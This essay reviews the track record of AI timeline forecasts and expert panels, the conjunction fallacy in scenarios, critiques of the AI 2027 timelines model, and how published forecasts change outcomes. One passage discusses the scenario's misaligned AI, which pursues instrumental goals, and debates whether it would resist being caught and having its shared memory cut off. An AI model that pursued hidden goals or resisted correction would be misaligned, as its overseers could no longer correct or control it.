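Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. All four results depended on how quickly AI systems in general improved, so they should not count as four separate mistakes. But both groups were too optimistic about some other new technologies. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the median expert expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups also greatly overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air.

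Across all 38 questions, the experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and both did far better than a sample of the public. The median of the participants' forecasts was more accurate than individual forecasts by about one standard deviation, a large gain. But there was only weak evidence that these medians beat a rule that predicted no change, and no evidence that they beat a rule that extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute says the simple rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly.

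### Why the two groups did not converge

The tournament's main purpose was to produce shared estimates of long-term risks. *The Extinction Tournament*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes the hope that discussion would combine the experts' knowledge with the superforecasters' skill, but this did not happen. According to the Longterm Wiki, an online reference work, the median expert gave a 3% chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%.

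Neither group had much reason to defer to the other. The experts knew more about the subject and the superforecasters had better records, but nobody had a record on questions about human extinction. When the institute later compared accuracy on the 38 resolved questions with beliefs about long-term risk, the correlations were all close to zero, so even those results would not have shown participants which view of long-term risk to trust.

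To find evidence that might settle the dispute sooner, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a follow-up project with 22 people who disagreed strongly. The concerned group gave a 20% chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, and the sceptical group gave 0.12%. Together they looked for questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would most change their minds.

To see how hard that is, suppose both groups agree on a warning sign that is ten times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in a safe one, and the sign then appears. By Bayes' rule, the sceptics' estimate should rise from 0.12% to about 1.2%, and the concerned group's from 20% to about 71%. Both groups would have updated correctly, but the gap between them would have grown from about 20 percentage points to about 70. To raise the sceptics' estimate to 20%, the sign would have to be about 200 times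 as likely in the dangerous world, and few events before 2030 could be that informative.

Sarma and colleagues suggest that more data might not settle some disputes about AGI, because the field has no shared standard for what counts as evidence. If so, more months of discussion would probably not have helped.

### What later panels and surveys expected

The survey of AI researchers led by Katja Grace has a much bigger sample, drawn from people who had recently published at leading AI conferences, but its long-range medians are unstable. Between the 2022 and 2023 rounds, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task moved from 2060 to 2047, and the date for full automation of labour moved from 2164 to 2116. ChatGPT came out between the two rounds, but the release of one product is weak grounds for moving a forecast forward by 48 years.

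Nobody can check those dates yet, but a later round included a question that has since been answered. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that more than 1,000 researchers were asked in December 2024 when AI would solve an unsolved mathematical problem as hard as the Millennium Prize Problems. Their median answer was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published its AI agents' computer-checked solution to one of the prize problems, which concerns the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow.

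The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP, collects new forecasts every month, so it should eventually produce a proper track record. The institute's *Introducing LEAP* lists 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists, 119 policy specialists, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, attribute about half the variation in the experts' forecasts to disagreement between experts and half to each expert's own uncertainty. (The r in the formula is a different quantity, which concerns errors and can't be calculated until the outcomes are known.) Forecasts barely differed between professions. Only 32 of 408 comparisons were statistically significant, which is close to what chance alone would produce. Adding economists to a panel of computer scientists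 may therefore bring less independence than hoped.

So far, LEAP's forecasts have mostly underestimated how fast AI capabilities would advance. In 2025 the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040, and a quarter of the experts gave 30% or less. Only 23% of the experts expected AI to master FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2030. According to Todd's figures, the best score had reached 94% by September 2026.

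*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) records the clearest miss. When the survey opened on 20 April 2026, the longest 80% time horizon of any AI system was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. Most of the progress the panel had expected over eight months had arrived in less than three weeks. The experts' median date for an eight-hour horizon was 2030. If the horizon doubled every seven months from three hours, a slower pace than most recent estimates, it would reach eight hours early in 2027.

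Todd, a member of the panel, also predicted progress that was too slow, with a forecast of 97% on FrontierMath for 2030. Todd explains that in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so many of the forecasts fell halfway between the fast trend and the older, slower one. Todd also reports misjudging how benchmark scores grow. When progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2% to 4% is the same size as a rise from 10% to 20%, so a forecaster who sees a gain of two percentage points and expects two more will be much too low.

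According to Todd, superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts did somewhat better, and only the heads of AI companies were mostly too optimistic. Events those leaders expected in six months tended to take six to eighteen. Todd counts AI 2027 among the most accurate forecasts of the period. Todd chose the comparisons and had argued for short timelines, so a less sympathetic judge might have picked a more mixed list. The tournament's results still support Todd's account. Most forecasters, however, correctly expected little effect on GDP and employment by now.

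LEAP's long-range forecasts need careful reading. The Forecasting Research Institute reports a median AGI date of 2050, but this assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, and the median expert gave that an 80% chance. Combining the two medians suggests roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 and a 50% chance some years later. The institute also misinterpreted the answers to an earlier question. It had asked panellists what share of the panel would, in 2030, choose each of three scenarios as closest to reality, and it reported the average answer of 23% for the "rapid" scenario as a probability. But a panellist could be nearly certain that 23% of the panel would choose that scenario without thinking the scenario 23% likely. A critic writing as titotal explained the mistake in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, and the institute corrected the wording.

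### A crowd that expected fast progress

In the AI Digest survey for 2025, 421 people forecast what AI would achieve by the end of that year. Epoch AI analysed the results with the AI Digest and the AI Futures Project. Most participants came through the AI Digest's newsletter and its posts on X. Half expected that by 2030 machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, so their views were much closer to the AI 2027 team's than to the LEAP panel's.

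| Question | When the survey opened | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks; 1 is a human baseline) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
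| Americans who named technology as the country's biggest problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

These are good forecasts of benchmark scores, although later participants had less progress to predict because OpenAI's o3 model raised the best FrontierMath score to 24% and the best SWE-bench score to 71.7% while the survey was open. On the real-world questions, the crowd's forecasts were barely half the companies' actual revenue and about three times the actual level of public concern. An out-of-date starting figure explains part of the revenue error. But many participants considered growth of at most threefold, which would have given only $19.2 billion even from the correct starting figure of $6.4 billion.

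The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median participant gave a 60% chance that the cybersecurity rating would rise and a 65% chance that the autonomy rating would, and both rose. The rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks also rose, though the forecast chance was only 30%. Epoch AI counts this as an underestimate, but events with a 30% chance should happen fairly often.

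AI 2027 also overestimated SWE-bench scores and public attention to AI. The crowd of 421 people and the small team behind the scenario made two of the same mistakes, as one would expect if they shared sources and assumptions. A planner who checked the scenario against the crowd's forecasts would have gained some false confidence.

The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, has a longer record than any of these surveys, though it is not a crowd forecast. Each edition makes up to ten predictions for the next year, and the following edition grades them. Of 69 predictions from 2018 to 2025, the authors count 33 as correct, 13 as partly correct and 23 as wrong, which is 57% with half credit for partly correct ones. In an earlier count of 59, their predictions scored 75% on the AI industry and 63% on research, but 38% on both geopolitics and investment, which had only four predictions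 each.

Most of the report's misses were too early. In 2018, for example, it predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chipmakers would become an explicit part of the trade conflict between the United States and China within a year. Chips were at the centre of American export controls by 2022. The superforecasters erred in the opposite direction. The difference probably reflects the report's purpose, since an annual list of striking predictions has little room for events that are five years away. The 57% success rate also doesn't measure calibration, because the report doesn't attach probabilities to its predictions. The same rate would show good calibration if the writers had thought each prediction 50% likely, but overconfidence if they had thought each 90% likely.

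### What a good short-range record proves

One outcome can't establish a forecaster's calibration. Suppose one forecaster gives a 10% chance that AGI arrives by 2030 and another gives 40%. If AGI arrives by then, the result favours the second forecaster by four to one. If it doesn't, the result favours the first by only 1.5 to one (90% against 60%). Either way, a planner would learn little about how far to trust their forecasts for 2040.

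Two results count against the usual remedy of judging forecasters on questions with early answers and assuming that the skill carries over. One is the tournament's near-zero correlations. The other comes from the AI Digest survey, where participants who expected human-level machines by 2030 were about as accurate on the questions for 2025 as those who expected them later. Someone can expect benchmark scores to rise quickly and still think that benchmarks have little to do with human-level AI, so even a perfect forecast of the scores would not settle the disagreement over when human-level AI will arrive.

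Short-range questions also reward forecasters for predicting that nothing unusual will happen this year, since that is usually right and makes them look well calibrated. The same habit is dangerous in long-range forecasts of AGI, where forecasters are trying to predict the year in which something unusual does happen.

AI forecasting systems also do worse on questions about AI than on ordinary questions. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that the best systems equal or beat top human forecasters on traditional questions, although in Wilson's results the professionals kept a small lead that was not statistically significant. But in the summer of 2026, the top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year, and OpenAI published the Navier–Stokes solution within months. Alexander says both kinds of forecaster have underestimated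 AI progress every year, which makes this miss less likely to be bad luck.

The wording of a question can make a crowd's forecast later or earlier. *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024), a question on the public forecasting site Metaculus, had a median of December 2035 from only 17 people. It requires the AI to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the proof, so some of the expected delay may come from people and journals. Sarma and colleagues point out that forecasting sites have to give AGI a narrow, checkable definition, which probably makes their dates earlier than those in expert surveys. The Metaculus community is well calibrated on the questions that have resolved, but its median for AGI moved from about 2070 to about 2033 between 2020 and early 2026.

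Another weakness of experts' dates for AGI is that they looked no different from those of non-experts, or from predictions that had already failed, in an analysis of 95 AI timeline predictions cited by Sarma and colleagues. Forecasters tended to put AGI 15 to 25 years ahead, regardless of when they made the prediction. The data are limited, but Grace's survey in 2023 and LEAP in 2026 both gave medians 24 years ahead.

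### RAND's ranking of signals

Sarma and colleagues, writing for RAND in 2026, rank the available evidence by how robust they think each signal is.

| Signal | Robustness | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in computing power | High | AI needs it, but it does not guarantee capability |
| Capital investment | High | Markets can be irrational |
| Forecasts of AGI moving earlier | High | Definitions vary and participants may be biased |
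| Scaling laws (steady gains from more computing power and data) continuing to hold | Medium | They may break if methods change |
| Specific dates for AGI | Low | No track record, and small changes in assumptions move them a lot |
| Forecasts of economic impact | Low | Disciplines disagree, and the speed of adoption is unclear |

The ratings measure how consistent each signal is and how independent its sources are, not how well it predicts when AGI will arrive. Computing power rates high because analysts can measure it and agree on the trend, but someone could accept the trend and still believe that AGI needs a different kind of AI. The researchers also based the ratings on their own judgement from a broad reading of the field, not on a test against outcomes.

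Two of the high ratings look too generous, even on independence. As Sarma and colleagues acknowledge, the companies that invest the most also tend to predict the earliest arrival, so their spending and their forecasts partly reflect the same opinion. Forecasts did shift toward earlier dates over five years, and in 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of five types of expert, every group had shortened its estimates. But many of these people share networks and news, so their shared shift may amount to far fewer than five independent confirmations.

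If forecasters expect their next revision to bring AGI closer, they should make it now, so a long run of revisions in one direction suggests that they have been slow to absorb the evidence. The panels' record fits this explanation. But the pattern doesn't show how much of the lag remains, and the many forecasters who moved their dates later in 2025 had to reverse course within months. The ranking gives officials good reason to take early arrival seriously, but almost no help in choosing between 2028 and 2038.

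## How much confidence can one detailed storyline carry?

Neither the graded predictions nor the expert panels can settle when AGI will arrive, so a planner also has to judge how likely a story as long and specific as AI 2027 could be. Readers can easily trust the story too much because it is vivid, or just as easily dismiss its ending because the story as a whole is improbable.

### Why detail makes a story less likely

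The conjunction rule says that two things cannot be more likely to happen together than either one is to happen at all. Every future in which China steals an AI model and the American government then takes charge of the company is also a future in which China steals the model. For a chain of ten events, the probability of the whole is

P(A₁) × P(A₂ given A₁) × … × P(A₁₀ given A₁ to A₉)

If a storyline has ten steps, and each is 80% likely once the earlier ones have happened, the whole storyline is only about 11% likely (0.8¹⁰). If each step is 90% likely, the figure rises to about 35%. Each step would have to be about 93% likely for the whole storyline to have an even chance.

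The probability of each event in a storyline depends on the events before it, which critics of scenarios sometimes forget. Suppose the theft and the government takeover each have a 50% chance overall, but the takeover has a 90% chance if the theft happens. The probability of both is then 45%, not the 25% that comes from multiplying the two overall figures. Ignoring these links can make a coherent story seem much less likely than it is.

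Even with the links included, AI 2027 as written is improbable. The
storyline required a specific goal for its misaligned AI, so AI 2027 describes a system that pursues, for their own sake, the things that help with almost any goal. On AXRP, Lifland recalled giving that choice a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%. The full storyline can't be more likely than that, even if everything else were certain.

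### What the experiments found

People often judge such combinations badly. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) asked one group to estimate how many seven-letter words ending in "ing" would appear in four pages of a novel, and another group how many seven-letter words with "n" in sixth place would appear. Every word of the first kind is also of the second kind, so the second number can't be smaller. But the median estimates were 13.4 for the "ing" words and 4.7 for the larger class. People seem to have judged "ing" words to be more common because they come to mind easily.

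Tversky and Kahneman's best-known test describes Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cared about social justice as a student. Participants ranked eight statements about her by probability. The great majority ranked "bank teller and active in the feminist movement" above "bank teller", because the added detail fits the description. Training in statistics didn't prevent this error, which appeared among undergraduates with none, graduate students with some, and doctoral students in decision science at Stanford. In all 12 comparisons, which covered Linda and a similar character called Bill, participants ranked the combination as more probable, on average, than the less likely of its two parts.

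Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Conjunction Fallacy* describes another of their experiments, which is closer to scenario writing. One group of forecasters estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations. A separate group estimated the chance of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and a suspension of relations. The second group gave the higher probability, even though its scenario required both events to happen.

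Some psychologists dispute how general these errors are. Collins, in *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*, reviews Gerd Gigerenzer's argument that many of them disappear when questions ask about frequencies ("how many out of 100?") rather than probabilities. Asking about frequencies may well help, but the question about words in a novel already did, and people still got it wrong. The diplomatic experiment has a different weakness, because forecasters who read about an invasion of Poland learned of a plausible cause that the other group may not have considered. Part of their higher estimate could therefore have been reasonable. If so, the other group had too little imagination, which is the fault that scenarios are supposed to correct.

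*Expert Political Judgment* (2005), by Philip Tetlock, tested whether considering several scenarios corrects the effect of reading one. Experts worked through scenarios of Canada's future, including ones in which Quebec seceded, and gave probabilities for a set of outcomes that covered every possibility without overlapping, so the probabilities should have added up to 100%. After the exercise, the experts tended to raise their estimates for many of the outcomes they had imagined without lowering the others enough, and the totals went well above 100%. The effect was strongest among the "foxes", Tetlock's name for experts who draw on many ideas. Foxes were the better forecasters in the rest of the study, but here their open-mindedness seems to have made them easier to persuade. Reading more scenarios is therefore not enough to correct the effect of reading one, and readers also have to make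 their probabilities add up to 100%.

### Many routes to the same ending

The opposite error is to conclude that an outcome is unlikely because one storyline leading to it is unlikely. Tversky and Kahneman state that the probability of an event is the sum of the probabilities of all the separate ways it can happen. The table illustrates this with invented figures for the chance that a government takes control of a leading AI company by some date, divided by what prompts the takeover.

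| What prompts the takeover | Probability |
|---|---|
| Foreign spies steal a model (the published storyline) | 11% |
| Criminals use AI in a large cyberattack | 9% |
| A military crisis | 8% |
| The company asks for protection | 7% |
| The company runs out of money | 5% |
| **Any of these** | **40%** |

The storyline has an 11% chance of happening, and a takeover by any route has a 40% chance, so the other routes account for 29 percentage points. If the storyline fails because the company's security holds, those routes still make up 29 of the remaining 89 points, and the chance of a takeover falls only to about 33%. A reader who rejected the takeover along with the storyline would make a large mistake. If the other routes had added up to just 1%, the same failure would have cut the chance of a takeover from 12% to about 1%. Readers can't tell which case applies from the storyline alone,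 because it describes only one route.

The same reasoning gives a reason to doubt the dates in AI 2027. Replying to an alternative scenario with a market crash, a conflict over Taiwan and public protests, Kokotajlo and colleagues considered three such shocks, each with a 30% chance. Like the surprises with a 3% monthly chance, each is too unlikely to include in the story, but if they are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. Kokotajlo and colleagues say this partly explains why their median dates were later than the year in the title. Lifland has since said that the team probably included too few surprising events, although each one would have given critics another improbable detail to attack.

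More routes don't help if they all depend on the same doubtful step. If every takeover in the table required AI that can do most AI research, and the figures assumed such AI would exist, a reader who gave it only a 50% chance would have to halve the total to 20%. Most events in AI 2027 after early 2027 depend on a step like this, the automation of coding. The date for that step came from a quantitative model.

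### How the model behind the dates works

Lifland and Jurkovic forecast the arrival of the superhuman coder in two ways. The simpler one extends METR's trend in time horizons to the length each of them thought necessary, starting with a doubling time of 4.5 months (with an 80% range of 2.5 to 9). Lifland put 45% on exponential growth, in which every doubling takes equally long, and 45% on "superexponential" growth, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. He put the remaining 10% on doublings getting slower. The model then shortens the wait to account for AI speeding up AI research. It adds about four months for making the system fast and cheap enough, and subtracts about one because companies have better models internally than they release. The model runs many times with values drawn from the forecasters' ranges, which produces a spread of dates instead of a single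 date.

The other method, which the authors preferred, starts from the date when AI matches the best humans on the RE-Bench research tasks. It then adds time for each remaining gap between that test and real work, such as handling large codebases or working without outside feedback. Lifland's central estimates for the gaps add up to about 43 months at the 2024 rate of progress. Professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch used the same method, with the same gaps and RE-Bench date, but their estimates add up to about 75 months. Their median was 2032, four years after Lifland's.

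A commenter quoted in *Comments on AI 2027* objected that forecasters who list gaps usually discover new ones once the old ones have been crossed. The model did include an allowance for unknown gaps, which Lifland set at about five months and FutureSearch at about fifteen.

### What titotal found

In June 2025 titotal, the critic who also found the mistake in the LEAP survey and a physicist by profession, published a long critique of the model. The most important objections were about superexponential growth. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 90% as long, the total time for any number of doublings can never exceed

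4.5 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 45 months

The curve reaches an infinite time horizon after 45 months, at about the end of 2028. The table compares the curve with steady growth, without accounting for AI speeding up research.

| Doublings required | Steady doubling | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| 10 (Jurkovic's requirement) | 45 months | 29 months |
| 16 (Lifland's requirement) | 72 months | 37 months |
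| 52 (Lifland's requirement, from a start of 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes) | 234 months | 45 months |

The last row tests a deliberately absurd case in which today's AI is sixty billion times worse. That would delay the superhuman coder by over thirteen years under steady growth, but by only eight months on the superexponential curve. Another critic, Peter Johnson, said the model would predict AGI within a few years even if the starting point were a sloth with an abacus.

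The date at which the curve becomes infinite depends on only two numbers, the current doubling time and the rate at which doublings shorten. The original model set the rate at 10%, with no range around it. Lowering the rate to 5% moves the date from 45 months away to 90. With the rate kept at 10%, varying the current doubling time across the model's own range of 2.5 to 9 months moves the date from 25 months away to 90.

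Titotal also ran the model backwards and found that it matched the past poorly. It implied that, a few years earlier, research with AI tools had been slower than it would have been without AI. Several other curves fitted the few available data points about equally well but gave very different forecasts, from superhuman coders within a year to none ever. The team's published graph also showed an incorrect curve that the model had not produced.

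Outsiders disagreed about how much this mattered. The response *The practical value of flawed models* praised the critique, and the response's writer had already set the probability of superexponential growth to about zero when trying out the code. Mowshowitz, in *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, welcomed the substance of the critique but thought titotal sometimes demanded too close a match with past data.

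### The authors' reply

The AI Futures Project accepted several of these points in its *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* and paid titotal and Johnson $500 each. The poor match with the past came largely from a bug. The model assumed that AI was speeding up research by a factor of 1.1 at the start and would speed it up by 8.5 when the superhuman coder arrived. Lifland had intended a factor of 1.87 at the halfway point, but the code produced 3.06, which brought the median date forward by about nine months. With the bug fixed, the superexponential curve fitted past time horizons quite well, though the group admitted this was partly luck, since nobody had tested the fit before publication. The fix made the steady curve fit the earliest data worse.

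The corrections that titotal and Johnson prompted, along with a few smaller improvements, moved the time-horizon model's median date for a superhuman coder, using Lifland's inputs, from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of one by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. The AI Futures Project called such corrections normal in a young field and denied that they made the model "bad". A 30% chance is still high enough to worry a government, but the estimate fell this far with hardly any change in the evidence about AI. Lifland's overall median had been 2030 from the start, partly to allow for undiscovered errors, which turned out to be sensible.

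The group defended its assumption of superexponential growth. It argued that an AI better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon, since the measure compares AI with people. Exponential growth never reaches infinity, so growth must at some point become faster than exponential. The group also argued that long tasks reuse the same few skills, such as planning and noticing mistakes, so going from 1,000-year tasks to 2,000-year tasks should be easier than going from one minute to two. On the nanosecond problem, it replied that an AI with a far shorter horizon would also be at an earlier, slower part of the curve, so changing the horizon alone makes no sense.

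That answers the absurd case, but even if growth must eventually speed up, the argument doesn't show when the speed-up begins, and the forecast depends on the timing. Lifland tried to estimate the timing by judging how much harder some jumps in task length are than others, without knowing what the answers would imply for the model. The estimates implied that each doubling of task length is about 7% easier than the last between hours and weeks, and about 30% easier between weeks and years. They suggest a curve that starts more gently than the model's and steepens later. Lifland described this as weak evidence, but more substantial than most of what was available.

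Titotal also thought people should not base life decisions on a model supported by neither strong theory nor a good match with data. The group replied that some decisions involve a guess about AGI whether or not anyone writes it down. Someone who chooses law school, for example, is betting that lawyers will still have careers in ten years. This is a good reason to make the guess explicit, but doing so does not make it more accurate.

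### What changed in December 2025

The replacement model dropped the RE-Bench step, which the authors agreed had served little purpose. Its simulations begin in 2012, so that anyone can compare them with what has already happened. It also treats research taste and coding as separate skills.

With Lifland's central inputs and superexponential growth, the old time-horizon model forecast the superhuman coder for January 2027, and the new one forecast it for December 2031. The AI Futures Project attributed about two of the five years to a smaller speed-up from AI before coding is fully automated. The old model had ignored the fact that research gets harder as the easy discoveries run out, and it had overestimated how much early systems would help. Three other changes added about a year each: slower expected growth in computing power and staff, counting the computing power that researchers need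 for experiments, and new estimates of the inputs, which partly reflected slower progress than expected in time horizons. The group said that better modelling had changed its views more than new evidence had.

The new model kept the assumption that titotal had criticized most, superexponential growth. Lifland raised its probability from 45% to about 90%, but allowed its strength to vary. The choice of curve still mattered a great deal. When Kokotajlo switched to steady growth and left the other inputs unchanged, the forecast for full automation of coding moved five years later, to 2034, although steady growth at the faster recent pace gave 2030. The group's dates moved earlier again during 2026, but planners should remember that fixes to the model alone had shifted them by several years.

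### The dangers the authors list, and their defence

The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* lists several drawbacks of writing scenarios. Readers can get stuck on details because a story doesn't show which parts its writers are sure of or which parts the conclusion depends on. Scenarios also take longer to read than a list of principles, which is a problem for busy officials. Writers can suffer from "illusory confidence" when making a story concrete leaves them surer of it but still confused about the parts they skipped.

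The paper suggests that the biggest danger may be anchoring, or staying too close to one scenario when judging what else could happen. It links this to the "simulation heuristic", people's tendency to rate events as more likely when they can easily imagine them. This applies to writers at least as much as readers, since the people who spent a year on a scenario have imagined it in the most detail. The writers of AI 2027 also had a practical reason to keep the year they had chosen, because changing it would have required rewriting. The paper recommends writing several scenarios with different starting points, which should help if the writers also keep track of the probabilities, as Tetlock's experts did not.

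AI 2027 argues for concreteness on the grounds that a writer who must keep asking "what happens next?" finds problems that a general argument can hide, and it recommends the same exercise for testing policies. Readers can find problems too. In the scenario's slowdown ending, the company catches its misaligned AI and cuts off the memory that its copies share. Wei Dai, a commenter, asked why an AI that clever would not have seen this coming and resisted. Kokotajlo called it a good objection and said he had thought of it himself. He kept the scene because the AI might be brilliant at research but poor at office politics, or might not hear of the decision in time. He also conceded that a reader could find the slowdown ending less plausible because of the objection.

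Similarly, Titotal could find the nine-month bug because the team had published its code and numbers. Critics would have had nothing to check if the team had only stated that AGI might arrive in 2027.

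## What happens to a forecast when people act on it?

Publishing AI 2027 let critics check it, but it also let the officials and company leaders whose behaviour it predicts read it. Those readers need to know what a probability can tell them about their own choices, which would be hard to work out even if publishing the forecast changed nothing. They also need to know whether publishing it changes what happens, an effect social scientists call reflexivity.

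### A probability that already includes the reader's choice

Suppose a forecaster publishes a 70% chance that AI causes a disaster by 2035. The forecaster thinks a certain government has a 10% chance of intervening, and that the risk is 40% if it intervenes and 73.3% if it doesn't. The published figure is the average of the two risks, weighted by how likely the government is to choose each course:

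(0.1 × 0.4) + (0.9 × 0.733) = 0.7

The government sees only the 70% and may conclude that disaster is likely whatever it does. But the forecaster believes that intervention would cut the risk by 33 percentage points, or almost half. That belief barely affects the published figure because the forecaster doubts that the government will act. Other forecasters could give the same 10% chance of intervention and publish the same 70% while having very different beliefs about how much intervention would help.

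| What the forecaster thinks intervention does | Risk with it | Risk without it | Published risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helps a great deal | 40% | 73.3% | 70% |
| Makes no difference | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Makes disaster certain | 100% | 66.7% | 70% |

A government that trusted the forecaster would want to intervene in the first case, save its money in the second and stay out in the third, but it can't tell from the published figure which case it is in.

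The government also shouldn't treat the 70% as fixed, because that figure relies on an outsider's guess that there is a 10% chance the government will act, and the government itself decides whether to act. It should compare the 40% forecast if it acts with the 73.3% forecast if it doesn't. Similarly, a doctor who expects a patient to keep smoking may give a high overall chance of a heart attack, but that doesn't mean quitting is useless.

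The same mistake can produce false comfort. If the forecaster comes to think there is a 50% chance that the government will intervene, the overall risk falls to 56.7%, although the technology has not changed. If the lower figure then reassures a minister, who drops the plan to intervene, the risk goes back up to 73.3%.

For a reader with little influence, such as a small company, the two conditional figures would be nearly equal, so the overall figure would be enough. The problem is worst for the powerful readers that scenario writers most want to reach. The outcome in AI 2027 depends on a committee's vote, and its authors thought the committee was more likely to vote to race. A real member of such a committee could learn from this how the authors expect people in that job to vote, but not whether racing is wise.

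The AI Futures Project's AI 2040 gives separate dates for superintelligence, 2030 without government action and 2040 with it. The gap indicates how much the authors think government action matters, regardless of how likely it is. But the later date is part of a recommendation, so it reflects what the authors want governments to achieve more than what they predict intervention would achieve.

### Why a conditional forecast can still mislead

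Sarma and colleagues want forecasters to ask conditional questions, such as how timelines would change under different levels of investment or different diplomatic arrangements. That would help, but the difference between two conditional forecasts isn't always the effect of the action. Governments often intervene because they have seen something frightening, and whatever frightened them may also make disaster more likely.

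Suppose advanced AI is equally likely to prove hard or easy to control, and the government gets some warning of which.

| | Hard to control | Easy to control |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the government intervenes | 80% | 10% |
| Risk if it intervenes | 60% | 10% |
| Risk if it does not | 80% | 20% |

Intervention lowers the risk in both columns. Yet a perfectly accurate forecaster would report a 54% risk if the government intervenes and a 31% risk if it doesn't, because interventions happen mostly in the dangerous world. The government has a 45% chance of acting, and 40 of those 45 percentage points come from that world, so the 54% mostly describes it. Anyone who took the difference between the two forecasts as the effect of intervening would wrongly conclude that it adds 23 percentage points of risk.

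To find the effect of intervention, the forecaster has to keep the two worlds equally likely and change only the policy. The risk is then 35% if the government always intervenes and 50% if it never does, so intervention lowers the risk by 15 percentage points.

It helps to ask forecasters what the risk would be, on today's evidence, if the government announced a particular measure tomorrow. Some will still suspect that a government that acts tomorrow must have secret information. This is less of a problem for the government itself, which knows what information it has and can hold that constant while comparing its options.

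Some forecasts are conditional on an event rather than on anyone's choice. Kokotajlo and colleagues invited sceptics to bet on what would follow if an intelligence explosion happened in 2027 or 2028. These bets could test the later chapters of the scenario, but they wouldn't help an official who wants to know how to prevent the explosion.

### Prophecies that fulfil or defeat themselves

When people act on a false forecast, they can make it true. The sociologist Robert Merton named this effect in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948). He imagines a sound bank in 1932 that fails because its depositors hear a rumour that it is insolvent and rush to withdraw their money. He contrasts this with Halley's comet, whose orbit doesn't change when astronomers predict its return.

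In another of Merton's examples, which is closer to AI, two countries come to believe that war between them is inevitable. Each answers the other's "offensive" moves with "defensive" ones, both build up arms, and the expectation of war helps cause it. Anyone who predicted the war can then cite it as proof that they were right all along.

A forecast can also lead people to prevent the event it predicts, which Merton called a "suicidal prophecy". People who publish warnings usually hope for this. Kokotajlo and colleagues said their goal in AI 2027 was predictive accuracy, but they also hoped to start a conversation about how to steer toward better futures. If that conversation led people to avoid the scenario, the prediction would be wrong.

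To avoid seeing self-fulfilling prophecies everywhere, *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (Biggs, 2011) counts a belief as one only if a different belief would have led to a different outcome and at least some of the people involved misunderstand the cause. A bank run can meet this test because the depositors think the bank was failing anyway. British drivers know that they keep left only because everyone else does, so keeping left is a convention rather than a self-fulfilling prophecy. Biggs also asks whether a belief drives people's behaviour or merely excuses what they already wanted to do. This question matters a great deal for AI companies, which have commercial reasons to move quickly whatever forecasters publish.

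### Can a forecaster allow for the reaction?

A public forecast can be right even if people always respond to forecasts. Herbert Simon, writing about election polls, and Grunberg and Modigliani, in *The Predictability of Social Events*, showed this in 1954. The economist Oskar Morgenstern had argued in 1928 that such responses made accurate economic forecasts generally impossible.

Let p be the published probability of an event, and R(p) the event's actual probability once people have responded to p. A correct public forecast is a number that satisfies

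p = R(p)

If R is continuous, meaning that a small change in the forecast never causes a sudden jump in the outcome, at least one such number exists. With only one probability, R(0) can't be below 0 and R(1) can't be above 1, so R(p) − p is zero or more at p = 0 and zero or less at p = 1. Because R is continuous, R(p) − p must equal zero for at least one p from 0 to 1, and that forecast is correct. The 1954 papers used a more general result, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem.

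Suppose people take more precautions the more alarming the forecast is, so that

R(p) = 0.8 − 0.5p

If a forecaster publishes a 0% chance of an event, everyone is reassured and the actual chance is 80%. If the forecaster publishes 80%, people are alarmed enough to cut the chance to 40%. Assuming the chance falls linearly as the published forecast p rises, the forecast is correct when p = 0.8 − 0.5p. The solution is p ≈ 0.53, the forecast at which people take just enough precautions to make it accurate.

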